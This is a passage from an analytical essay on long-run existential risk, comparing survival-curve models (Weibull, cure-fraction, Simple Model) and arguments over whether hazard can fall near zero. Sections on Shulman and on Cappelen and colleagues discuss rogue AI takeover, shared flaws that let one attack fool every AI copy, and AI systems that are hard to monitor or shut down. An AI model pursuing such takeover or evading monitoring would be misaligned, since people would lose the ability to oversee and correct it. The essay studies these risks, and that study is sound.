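Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve. The log-logistic fits slightly better, and the two are similar around the 50 percent horizon, where there is plenty of data. But the 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours and a k of 0.6, it is about half a minute instead of ten minutes. Ord slightly favors the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he considers the 99 percent horizon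 deeply uncertain.

Task length may not even behave like time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyze 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and find that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

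The hazard may also fall only because the data mix easy tasks with hard ones. Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can resolve this ambiguity, but we cannot rerun a civilization's history.

### One civilization and no failures

For civilization, there is almost no data for the medical tests to use, because there is only one unit and it has not failed. Its observed survival curve is a flat line at 100 percent, which looks like a perfect plateau but would look the same just before a catastrophe. Maller and Zhou's test needs the date of the last failure, and Silva-Resende and colleagues cannot fit their curve without failures. Yuen and Musta's test needs a date after which catastrophe is practically impossible, but whether such a date exists is what is in dispute.

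The calibrated curves all give a 90 percent chance of surviving the first century, so surviving it wouldn't favor any of them. Surviving 1,000 years, which has an 80 percent chance under the calibrated mixture, would favor the mixture over a constant hazard by odds of 80 to 35. But it would favor the mixture over the Weibull curve with k = 0.5, under which catastrophe is eventually certain, by only 80 to 72. Yet the choice of curve makes an enormous difference to the long-run forecast.

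Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) reaches a similar result with a much more elaborate analysis, which estimates the probability that civilization collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years under three models of the hazard. In the first, danger is high for a limited period. In the second, civilization moves at random between several states with competing risks. In the third, the hazard depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop. All three take the natural background risk from the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. Sepulveda-Jimenez then updates the models on forecasts of extinction by 2100 from a tournament of experts and professional forecasters.

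Across models, the median probability of collapse ranges from about 0.01 to about 0.49. This range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes nearly all of it to the choice of model structure. A single figure for long-run risk therefore depends mostly on the structure assumed.

The comparison is well designed to show this because every structure starts from the same outside information. It is much weaker as an estimate of the risk itself. The forecasts are opinions, not observed catastrophes, and they stop at 2100, so more than nine tenths of the 1,000 years is extrapolation. They also concern extinction, whereas the models predict unrecoverable collapse. The analysis includes a parameter for the relationship between the two, but updating on the forecasts barely changes it. The range may also overstate the effect of structure alone, because the lowest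 figure applies to a "post-alignment" world, which suggests it assumes success with the main AI danger.

A 2026 forum post, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, argues more generally that another year without catastrophe is about equally consistent with a theory in which AI leads to doom and one in which everything turns out fine, so even a perfect reasoner's estimate would still depend mostly on its starting assumptions. It also argues that other evidence can widen disagreement. For example, if a new AI model finds many software vulnerabilities, people with different theories may draw opposite conclusions.

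A reader objected that the inhabitants of a planet never hit by a meteor could still use physics to predict the effects of a moon-sized one heading towards them. The author agreed, but replied that everyone accepts the mechanism in that case, whereas disagreements about AI are about the mechanism itself.

The post is right that a short record of survival can't distinguish between theories that both predicted it. But it goes too far in treating most other evidence as equally uninformative, since theories of AI catastrophe also predict earlier events, such as how often safeguards fail as systems become more capable. The post itself proposes that people with opposing theories agree in advance on such precursors and on what each would mean.

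## Could the hazard really become close to zero?

We can't use survival records to distinguish a near-zero hazard from a long delay, so people who disagree about long-run safety have to argue about its causes. Their estimates differ widely. Shulman's figure for a stable future, about one in a million per century, is 100,000 times lower than the calibration's 10 percent. At Shulman's rate, a civilization would have a 99 percent chance of lasting a million years.

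Some of the arguments affect the plateau, because they concern whether lasting safety is possible at all. Others affect how fast the hazard declines, or the rate r at which a safe civilization becomes unsafe again.

### Shulman's case for lasting safety

Shulman gives seven reasons to expect the hazard to approach zero within a few centuries:

| Development | Danger it would reduce | Part of the model it affects |
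|---|---|---|
| Wealth and better technology | Natural disasters | Rate of decline |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization | Pandemics and biological weapons | Rate of decline |
| Technology that protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Nuclear war | Rate of decline |
| Small, local supply chains | Industrial collapse | Rate of decline |
| Space settlement | Disasters confined to one place | Rate of decline |
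| Aligned AI that blocks rogue AI | AI takeover | Plateau and r |
| Treaties enforced by AI | War with weapons of mass destruction | r |

The first four don't require anyone to prevent every disaster. A nuclear war could still kill billions, but neutral countries would survive the cold, dark years after it, and local factories could replace the lost industry.

The last two matter most, because they are supposed to keep the hazard low for billions of years. A skeptic in the same discussion doubted that aligned AI could fend off attacks so consistently, and guessed that rogue AI alone might pose a risk of 1 to 5 percent per century. The chance of surviving 10,000 years would then be 37 percent at the lower risk and 0.6 percent at the higher, compared with 99.99 percent at Shulman's figure.

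Shulman replied that a rogue AI is especially dangerous today because it could multiply explosively, using resources that nobody else has claimed. Once aligned AI systems had claimed those resources, a new rogue would be vastly outnumbered and would face AI police. This is a good answer if a rogue AI needs resources to win, but a weaker one if a single destructive weapon would be enough. Outnumbering a rogue also helps only if the aligned systems don't share a flaw, since an attack that fools one copy of a system may fool every copy.

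The reply assumes that aligned AI already dominates, so it supports a low r but not Shulman's estimate that civilization has a better-than-even chance of reaching that state.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Shulman's figure requires an extremely low r. In the earlier race between catastrophe and safety, a civilization that loses its safety has about a 13 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe before regaining it. To keep the long-run hazard at one in a million per century, it could therefore lose its safety only about once every 13 million years. No human institution has lasted even a thousandth of that time without major changes.

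Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI as capable as people could remove these causes of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals, have AI systems carry them out, and compare later versions of those systems with the originals. They think an institution that was also too powerful to overthrow could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

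Storing the record is the easiest part. Suppose 21 computers each hold a copy of a charter, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption per year. Every year, the computers restore whichever version most of them hold. The charter is lost only if at least 11 copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 in 10^17. Over a billion years, the chance of losing it is about 1 in 30 million.

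Keeping many copies of an institution's charter protects it only against independent, random damage. Any mistake in the original would appear in every copy, and one attacker might be able to alter them all. The institution's values could also drift while the text stays the same, because people have to apply the charter to situations its writers didn't foresee.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls the claim about stability one of the weakest parts of his case and describes his main discussion of it as hand-wavy.

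The economist Robin Hanson adds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to "forever", but it hardly affects shorter forecasts. At Shulman's figure, a civilization would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long anyway.

### Does every safeguard eventually fail?

Yampolskiy argues from the record of earlier safeguards that safety can't last. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list picked locks, prison escapes, forged signatures and hacked computers, and conclude that every security system eventually fails. If yours has not failed, they write, "just wait longer." Ordinary cybersecurity can tolerate some successful attacks because people recover from them. But a single failure of a superintelligent system might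 leave no chance of recovery, so they argue that AI safety has to prevent every failure.

In the models, this claim means that r, or the hazard itself, has a positive floor. A list of failures is weak evidence for such a floor because it shows that safeguards often fail, but not how low their failure rate could go or whether it could keep falling. The list also omits locks that their owners replaced before anyone picked them.

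A civilization with several safeguards may survive even if each of them fails from time to time. Suppose it has five, each of which fails about once a decade and takes a month to repair, and any one of them is enough to prevent catastrophe. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are down at once at some point in a given century is about one in 4 million, which is below Shulman's figure.

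Correlated failures can undo nearly all of this protection. If just one failure in 10,000 disables all five safeguards at once, the risk rises to about 0.5 percent per century, more than 20,000 times higher. An intelligent attacker makes such failures more likely, because it can wait until the safeguards are weak or look for a flaw they share. It might also act before anyone could repair them. Yampolskiy's warning about recovery is therefore more persuasive than his claim that everything eventually fails.

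### New threats, old threats and a technological ceiling

For the total hazard to be finite, risk must fall, but it need not reach zero. Ord gives two reasons why it might fall without ever-greater effort. The first, in a passage quoted in *What is existential security*, is that some work, such as building better institutions or a better understanding of the dangers, reduces risk in many centuries at once. If each century's work permanently removed 30 percent of the remaining hazard, a civilization with a 10 percent risk in the first century would have a 70 percent chance of lasting forever.

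A hazard close to zero depends on the gains in protection being permanent. If a fifth of the protection built up so far (on a logarithmic scale) also erodes each century, the hazard levels off at about 1.8 percent per century. Catastrophe is then certain in the long run, even though the civilization never stops working on safety.

Ord's second reason is that technology may reach a ceiling, which would stop new technological dangers from appearing but would not remove the old ones. People would still know how to make the weapons they had already invented, and as equipment became cheaper, more people could make them. If ten laboratories together pose a 1 percent risk per century, a hundred such laboratories would pose a risk of almost 10 percent. Going from two hostile nuclear powers to twenty would raise the number of rival pairs from one to 190. Aligned AI could also remain dangerous, because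 someone could steal it or its goals could change, so it would need guarding as nuclear weapons do.

Defensive technology would presumably reach a ceiling as well. The balance between attack and defense might then last indefinitely, and the hazard would stay at whatever level that balance produced. A ceiling makes a near-zero hazard likely only if mature technology strongly favors defense. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether it does, and the answer mainly affects the plateau.

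### Is the present danger temporary?

Many people who think existential risk is high today also expect it to fall. According to this "time of perils" hypothesis, which Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines, risk will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the current dangerous period. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out, however, that if powerful technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future even more dangerous. He examines growing wisdom, growing wealth and space settlement as three reasons to expect risk to fall instead.

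The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity's wisdom had fallen behind its power, and Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad objects that neither shows how such improvements would reduce risk by a large enough factor. For example, several countries each contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so if one of them began to act for all of humanity, it would protect at most 20 times as many people.

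Even if risk fell in the same proportion, from 10 to 0.5 percent per century, humanity would have a 61 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years but less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 100,000. Thorstad also doubts that governments could become much more patient than their voters.

Richer societies could spend more on safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. Safety technology can also create new dangers, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth may be able to steer one towards it.

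These are good reasons to doubt that any one trend would be enough. Several together could do much more, since four independent 20-fold reductions would lower the hazard by a factor of 160,000. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown where even one such reduction would come from.

The largest gap in Thorstad's argument is that he sets aside, in a footnote, the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. Shulman's case depends mainly on such developments, so Thorstad's objections don't refute it, but they do show how much of the case for near-zero hazard depends on AI.

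Weak arguments that risk will fall are not strong evidence that it will stay high. Humanity's long survival shows that natural risk was low in the past. If total risk is high now, it could return to a low level, stay high, or rise and fall repeatedly. Without a detailed theory of technology, it is hard to justify near-certainty about any of these. Even a 5 percent chance of reaching near-zero hazard would account for most of the forecast probability of surviving the next 100,000 years.

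### Does it help to settle space?

Thorstad thinks that settling other planets would mostly protect against dangers that contribute little to the total risk. Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, but the risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 and the risk from climate change at one in 1,000. Eliminating both would lower the total only from about 16.7 to 16.6 percent. Most of the rest comes from dangers that could travel between planets, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, and a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop an AI that had taken control of Earth.

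Matthew Rendall defends settlement in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, arguing that our species, like others, is more likely to survive if it is widely distributed. This holds for dangers that strike one place at a time. Thorstad also accepts that the distances between stars might give settlers years of warning, but only many millennia from now.

Settlement could even raise the hazard. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes disasters that could spread across a galaxy, such as self-replicating machines. If each of a billion inhabited star systems had a one in a billion chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent per century.

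A reply to the essay suggests that spacecraft leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light could permanently escape each other's disasters, which would reduce extinction risk to zero. Speed alone isn't enough. If a spacecraft travels at 99 percent of the speed of light, a danger that follows 1,000 years later at the speed of light will catch it 100,000 years after its departure. Permanent separation also requires the accelerating expansion of the universe, which eventually carries distant regions beyond each other's reach. Space settlement could therefore create a plateau, but it would most likely benefit people who travel extremely far before anything goes wrong.

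### Four ways to survive AI

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise doubts about each of their four survival stories. In the first, a scientific barrier prevents dangerous AI. This would mean that the world had always been safe from AI, which would raise the plateau. They doubt that such a barrier exists, partly because AI can help improve AI and partly because millions of human-level systems might be dangerous enough. AI has continued to improve rapidly since they wrote, which makes a barrier even less likely.

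A serious accident might lead to a ban, much as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, although car accidents kill more than a million people a year and have not led to a ban on cars. A ban would also have to last for thousands of years, and no lesson from an accident has ever guided technology for that long. The weak point is r, because any government that broke the ban could restart the danger.

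AI systems might also have goals that don't harm people, such as leaving Earth to explore space. Cappelen and colleagues expect that AI companies would then build new systems that they could use, so this kind of safety would not last either.

The last possibility is that people reliably detect and shut down dangerous systems. Most methods depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Better AI could improve these methods, but Cappelen and his coauthors expect that systems will sometimes become more dangerous than the safeguards can handle. Success could also create danger, because developers who trust their safeguards may build more powerful systems.

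Whether such dangerous periods make catastrophe certain depends on how the hazard declines. Suppose they come after 100, 200, 400 years and so on, and each carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The periods become rarer but never stop, so catastrophe is eventually certain. The chance of survival is 23 percent after a million years and 8 percent after a billion. If the risk also halved with each period, the chance of surviving forever would be about 81 percent.

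Safety doesn't have to be perfect over the few thousand years that Cappelen and his coauthors consider. A 90 percent chance of surviving 3,000 years allows a constant risk of about 0.35 percent per century, while the same chance of surviving a million years allows only about 1 in 95,000 per century.

They also estimate the chance that all four protections fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is about 66 percent. The later estimates need to account for why the earlier protections failed. If AI systems that oppose human interests are also hard to monitor, the last protection might have only a 10 percent chance of working. The probability of destruction would then be about 11 percent instead of 6.25 percent, even if the other three estimates stayed at 50 percent.

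### Stable but not safe

Technology that could preserve a good government for millions of years could also preserve a dictatorship. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better, other than by preventing extinction*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists several developments that could lock in the course of the future. They include institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, and the first immortal beings. He thinks they are fairly likely within our lifetimes, although he isn't very confident.

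*Persistent Path-Dependence*, a longer paper by MacAskill at Forethought, estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. It argues that the future may become hard to change, but does not argue that it will be safe.

After a permanent dystopia begins, the hazard may be zero, but only because humanity's potential is already gone. This is not existential security.

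Leaving out permanent dystopias can make a forecast look far too good. In the race model, a civilization has an 87 percent chance of reaching a permanently stable state before a catastrophe. If a quarter of those states are dystopias, the chance of existential security is only 65 percent, but a survival curve that tracked only extinction would still level off at 87 percent.

People can also disagree about which stable states are catastrophes. Cappelen and his coauthors describe a future in which AI rules the Earth and leaves people in something like a wildlife refuge. By their definition, this could count as survival. Someone who thinks humanity's potential includes self-government would call it a catastrophe, even if both sides agreed it would last for a billion years.

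A low r is therefore desirable only once a civilization has good institutions. Until then, being able to change course also lets it correct mistakes. In the race model, a small chance of losing safety hardly lowers survival over the first 1,000 years.

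## Delaying catastrophe or raising the chance that it never comes

An action that lowers existential risk can make more worlds permanently safe, or it can give unsafe worlds more time before catastrophe. Statisticians draw the same distinction when they compare medical treatments. *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models* (Linero, Rubio and Basak, 2026) divides the gain in average survival time up to a fixed horizon into a part due to cures and a part due to slower relapses. Its example is a breast cancer trial comparing paclitaxel with a harsher combination of two other drugs. The treatments differed only mildly over short horizons, and the combination's main advantage was that it cured more patients.

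A drug that cures some people changes who is left to relapse, so comparing only the patients who relapse would be misleading. In *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models*, Torrini, Amico and colleagues (2026) therefore sort patients into four groups by which treatments would cure them: both, only the new one, only the old one, or neither.

Existential risk policies divide possible worlds in the same way. A policy that makes 3 percent of worlds safe but prevents another 2 percent from becoming safe raises the cure fraction π by one percentage point. In worlds that fail under either policy, the policy that delays catastrophe longer is better. A civilization that has survived so far could belong to any of the four groups.

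### Ten million years or 29

Take the earlier mixture in which 80 percent of worlds are safe and the rest have a half-life of 100 years, and suppose that nothing can last beyond a billion years. A vulnerable world survives for 144 years on average (100/ln 2), so the expected number of years is

0.8 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.2 × 144.

Raising π by one percentage point gives 1 percent of worlds a billion years instead of 144, which adds about 10 million expected years. Doubling the half-life gives the vulnerable 20 percent another 144 years on average, which adds about 29 expected years.

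Anyone who looked only at this century's risk would rank these actions the other way round. Doubling the half-life cuts the risk from 10 to 5.9 percent, while the extra point on π cuts it only to 9.5 percent. Even two actions with the same effect on this century's risk can differ enormously in the long run:

| Action | Risk this century | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Raise π from 80 to 81 percent | 9.5 percent | 10 million |
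| Lengthen the half-life from 100 to 107.6 years | 9.5 percent | 2.2 |
| Raise π from 80 to 88.3 percent | 5.9 percent | 83 million |
| Double the half-life to 200 years | 5.9 percent | 29 |

The ranking also depends on the horizon:

| Horizon in years | Years gained from one point on π | Years gained from doubling the half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 29 |
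| 1 billion | 10 million | 29 |

The two actions are equally valuable at a horizon of about 3,000 years. Someone who cares only about people alive today should prefer the longer half-life, and *High risk, low reward* notes that some efforts to reduce risk may be worthwhile for those people's sake alone.

### When buying time is worth more

Delay adds so little in this example because a vulnerable world can never become safe. Suppose instead that vulnerable worlds can become permanently safe, with a half-life of 1,000 years. Catastrophe, with a half-life of 100 years, has ten times the rate, so only one vulnerable world in 11 reaches safety first. Doubling the half-life of catastrophe to 200 years raises that share to one in six.

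That is a gain of 7.6 percentage points among the vulnerable 20 percent of worlds, or 1.5 points overall. Doubling the half-life now adds about 15 million years instead of 29 million. This is still more than making another 1 percent of worlds safe from the start, which adds only about 9 million years because some of those worlds would have become safe anyway.

An extra year in a vulnerable world can be worth more for the chance of reaching safety than for the year itself, even when that chance is very small. Over a billion-year horizon, this is true whenever the chance is above about one in a billion per year.

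All this assumes that the delay postpones catastrophe without postponing safety. A pause that halved both rates would leave the chance of reaching safety first at one in 11 and add only about 24 expected years. The case for a pause in AI development therefore depends heavily on whether safety research continues during it.

### The Simple Model

Some of the best-known calculations in this field leave out permanent safety altogether. Thorstad attributes what he calls the Simple Model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and that nothing after a catastrophe has any value. The future is then worth

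v × ((1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …) = v(1 − r)/r,

or nine centuries at a risk of 10 percent.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing later. Each term in the sum contains this century's chance of survival exactly once. Replacing 1 − r with 1 − (1 − f)r in that place gives a total of v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r. The action is worth the difference between the two totals:

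v(1 − r + fr)/r − v(1 − r)/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving it adds half a century to expected survival whether r is large or small. If r is 10 percent, halving it saves 5 percent of civilizations, each of which can expect ten centuries, including the present one. If r is 1 percent, halving it saves only 0.5 percent of civilizations, but each can expect 100 centuries.

In *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), an account of the model published under the name Thomas Sittler, Adamczewski quotes Ord's conclusion that there is "no sweet spot" between a high risk, which leaves little future to save, and a low one, which leaves little risk to remove. Ord thinks that half a century fits how hard it would be to halve the risk, since people might have to give up new technologies or accept much more surveillance.

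Even a permanent cut in risk has limited value if the remaining risk is constant. Thorstad shows that cutting the risk in every century by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the starting risk per century. At a starting risk of 10 percent, a permanent 90 percent cut is worth 90 centuries. Raising π, the probability that catastrophe never comes, by one percentage point adds more than a thousand times as much over a billion years.

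### What a plateau changes

Using a survival curve with a plateau means no longer assuming that every later century is as dangerous as this one. How much this changes an action's value depends on which civilizations the action saves.

Suppose the hazard fades in every world, as in the defective Gompertz model whose survival curve levels off at 81 percent. Cutting this century's risk from 10 to 9 percent saves 1 percent of civilizations, and each of them then has a 90 percent chance of lasting the full billion years. The cut adds about 9 million expected years, compared with 10 years in the Simple Model.

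In the mixture model, the same cut only postpones failure in vulnerable worlds, where the Simple Model applies exactly. A 10 percent cut is therefore worth ten years in the 20 percent of worlds that are vulnerable, or two years on average. The two models have almost identical survival curves, but the value of the same cut differs between them by a factor of more than four million.

*High risk, low reward* also considers a high risk that lasts for N centuries and then drops. A future at the lower risk is worth V_SAFE, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

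fv(1 − (1 − r)^N) + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_SAFE.

The first part is never more than fv, so a large value has to come from the second, which shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. Thorstad assumes a 20 percent risk per century that later falls to 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is then worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts 50.

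Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left. Thorstad doubts that the risk to humanity will fall far enough or soon enough, but in his formula the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on whether it does.

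### A floor that decides the answer

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, extends the Simple Model to 20 scenarios, each combining one of four paths for risk with one of five paths for the value of each year. Users can also choose how long an action's effect lasts.

The worked example assumes a one in five chance of catastrophe over the next 100 years, after which the risk falls to 0.01 percent a year, a figure Muñoz Morán chose "for no particular reason." If the universe lasts 10,000 years, halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours.

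The same figure is the model's default for the low-risk period, and critics have objected that it makes long survival practically impossible. Muñoz Morán's periods are years, and a risk of 0.01 percent a year gives a civilization a 99 percent chance of surviving any given century but only about a one in 10^43 chance of lasting another million years. A civilization that had already survived for two million years would have the same chance of reaching three million. If the figure applied to centuries instead, the chance of lasting a million years would be 37 percent.

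We can see how much the floor matters by extending the example's horizon to a billion years and changing only the long-run risk. The last column gives the value of raising π by one percentage point in the earlier mixture if its safe worlds have the same floor.

| Floor per year | Survival over one century at the floor | Years gained by halving the risk for five years | Years gained from one point on π |
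|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 percent | 45 | 99 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99 percent | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999 percent | 450,000 | 1 million |
| 0 | 100 percent | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Lowering the floor by a factor of 100 makes both actions about 100 times more valuable, although it hardly changes the forecast for any one century. So anyone who chooses a floor because it looks small has already roughly determined how valuable lasting safety can be.

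Muñoz Morán proves that the value of reducing risk is finite in all these scenarios, even in an infinite universe, as long as the risk settles at a positive floor. The proof fails if the risk decays exponentially to zero. A finite value can still be enormous, so the choice of floor remains just as important.

Leaving out background risk causes the opposite error. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics* (Thorstad 2023) recalculates an estimate of the cost of reducing biological risks. The estimate had assumed that, without a biological catastrophe, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years. In the most favorable case, adding a total risk of 20 percent per century raises the cost per year of life saved from about 13 cents to $50.

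Muñoz Morán also suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, partly because someone else would eventually have done something similar. The same reason limits the value of even a permanent cure. If an action makes another 1 percent of worlds safe, but someone else would have done the same five years later, it helps only the worlds that would have failed in those five years. In the mixture example, its value falls from 10 million years to about 340,000.

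### Tiny hazards and vast horizons

The figure of 10 million years depends on a hazard that nobody has measured and a horizon about 200,000 times as long as recorded history. Thorstad objects that a small change in the total risk over such a period can require a huge change in the risk per century. With a constant hazard, even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Raising π by one percentage point also requires a huge change, because it means taking 1 percent of worlds from a 50 percent risk per century to almost none for ten million centuries.

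Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about risk in the distant future, and points out that later generations would have to cooperate. After one century at a risk of one in ten, it would take about 100,000 centuries without any risk to bring the average risk per century down to one in a million. His objection is strong against relying on a treaty that every generation must choose to keep, but weaker where a single change could remove a danger for good.

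Sittler connects the disagreement to where the risk comes from. If most of the risk has a few causes, a civilization that survives another 1,000 centuries has probably dealt with them, so its risk should be low. But if technology keeps producing new and independent dangers, even a risk of one in a million per century makes it very unlikely that a civilization lasts a billion years. Even a limited number of new technologies could make survival unlikely. If there were 500, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.7 percent.

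The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years below 1 percent. Sittler replies that surviving a billion years means surviving ten million centuries in a row, so a very low probability doesn't seem overconfident. This reply is convincing if each century brings a separate risk. But, as in Shulman's argument, a modest credence that each century doesn't bring a separate risk is enough to support Beckstead's 1 percent.

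Uncertainty about whether an action works at all is a more serious problem for the billion-year calculation. An action that might raise π by one percentage point has a higher expected value than a certain doubling of the half-life if its chance of working is above about 1 in 350,000. Nobody can reliably tell that chance from one ten times smaller, so it is reasonable to distrust a decision that depends on the difference. Over 10,000 years, the same action needs at least a 29 percent chance of working to match the expected value of doubling the half-life.
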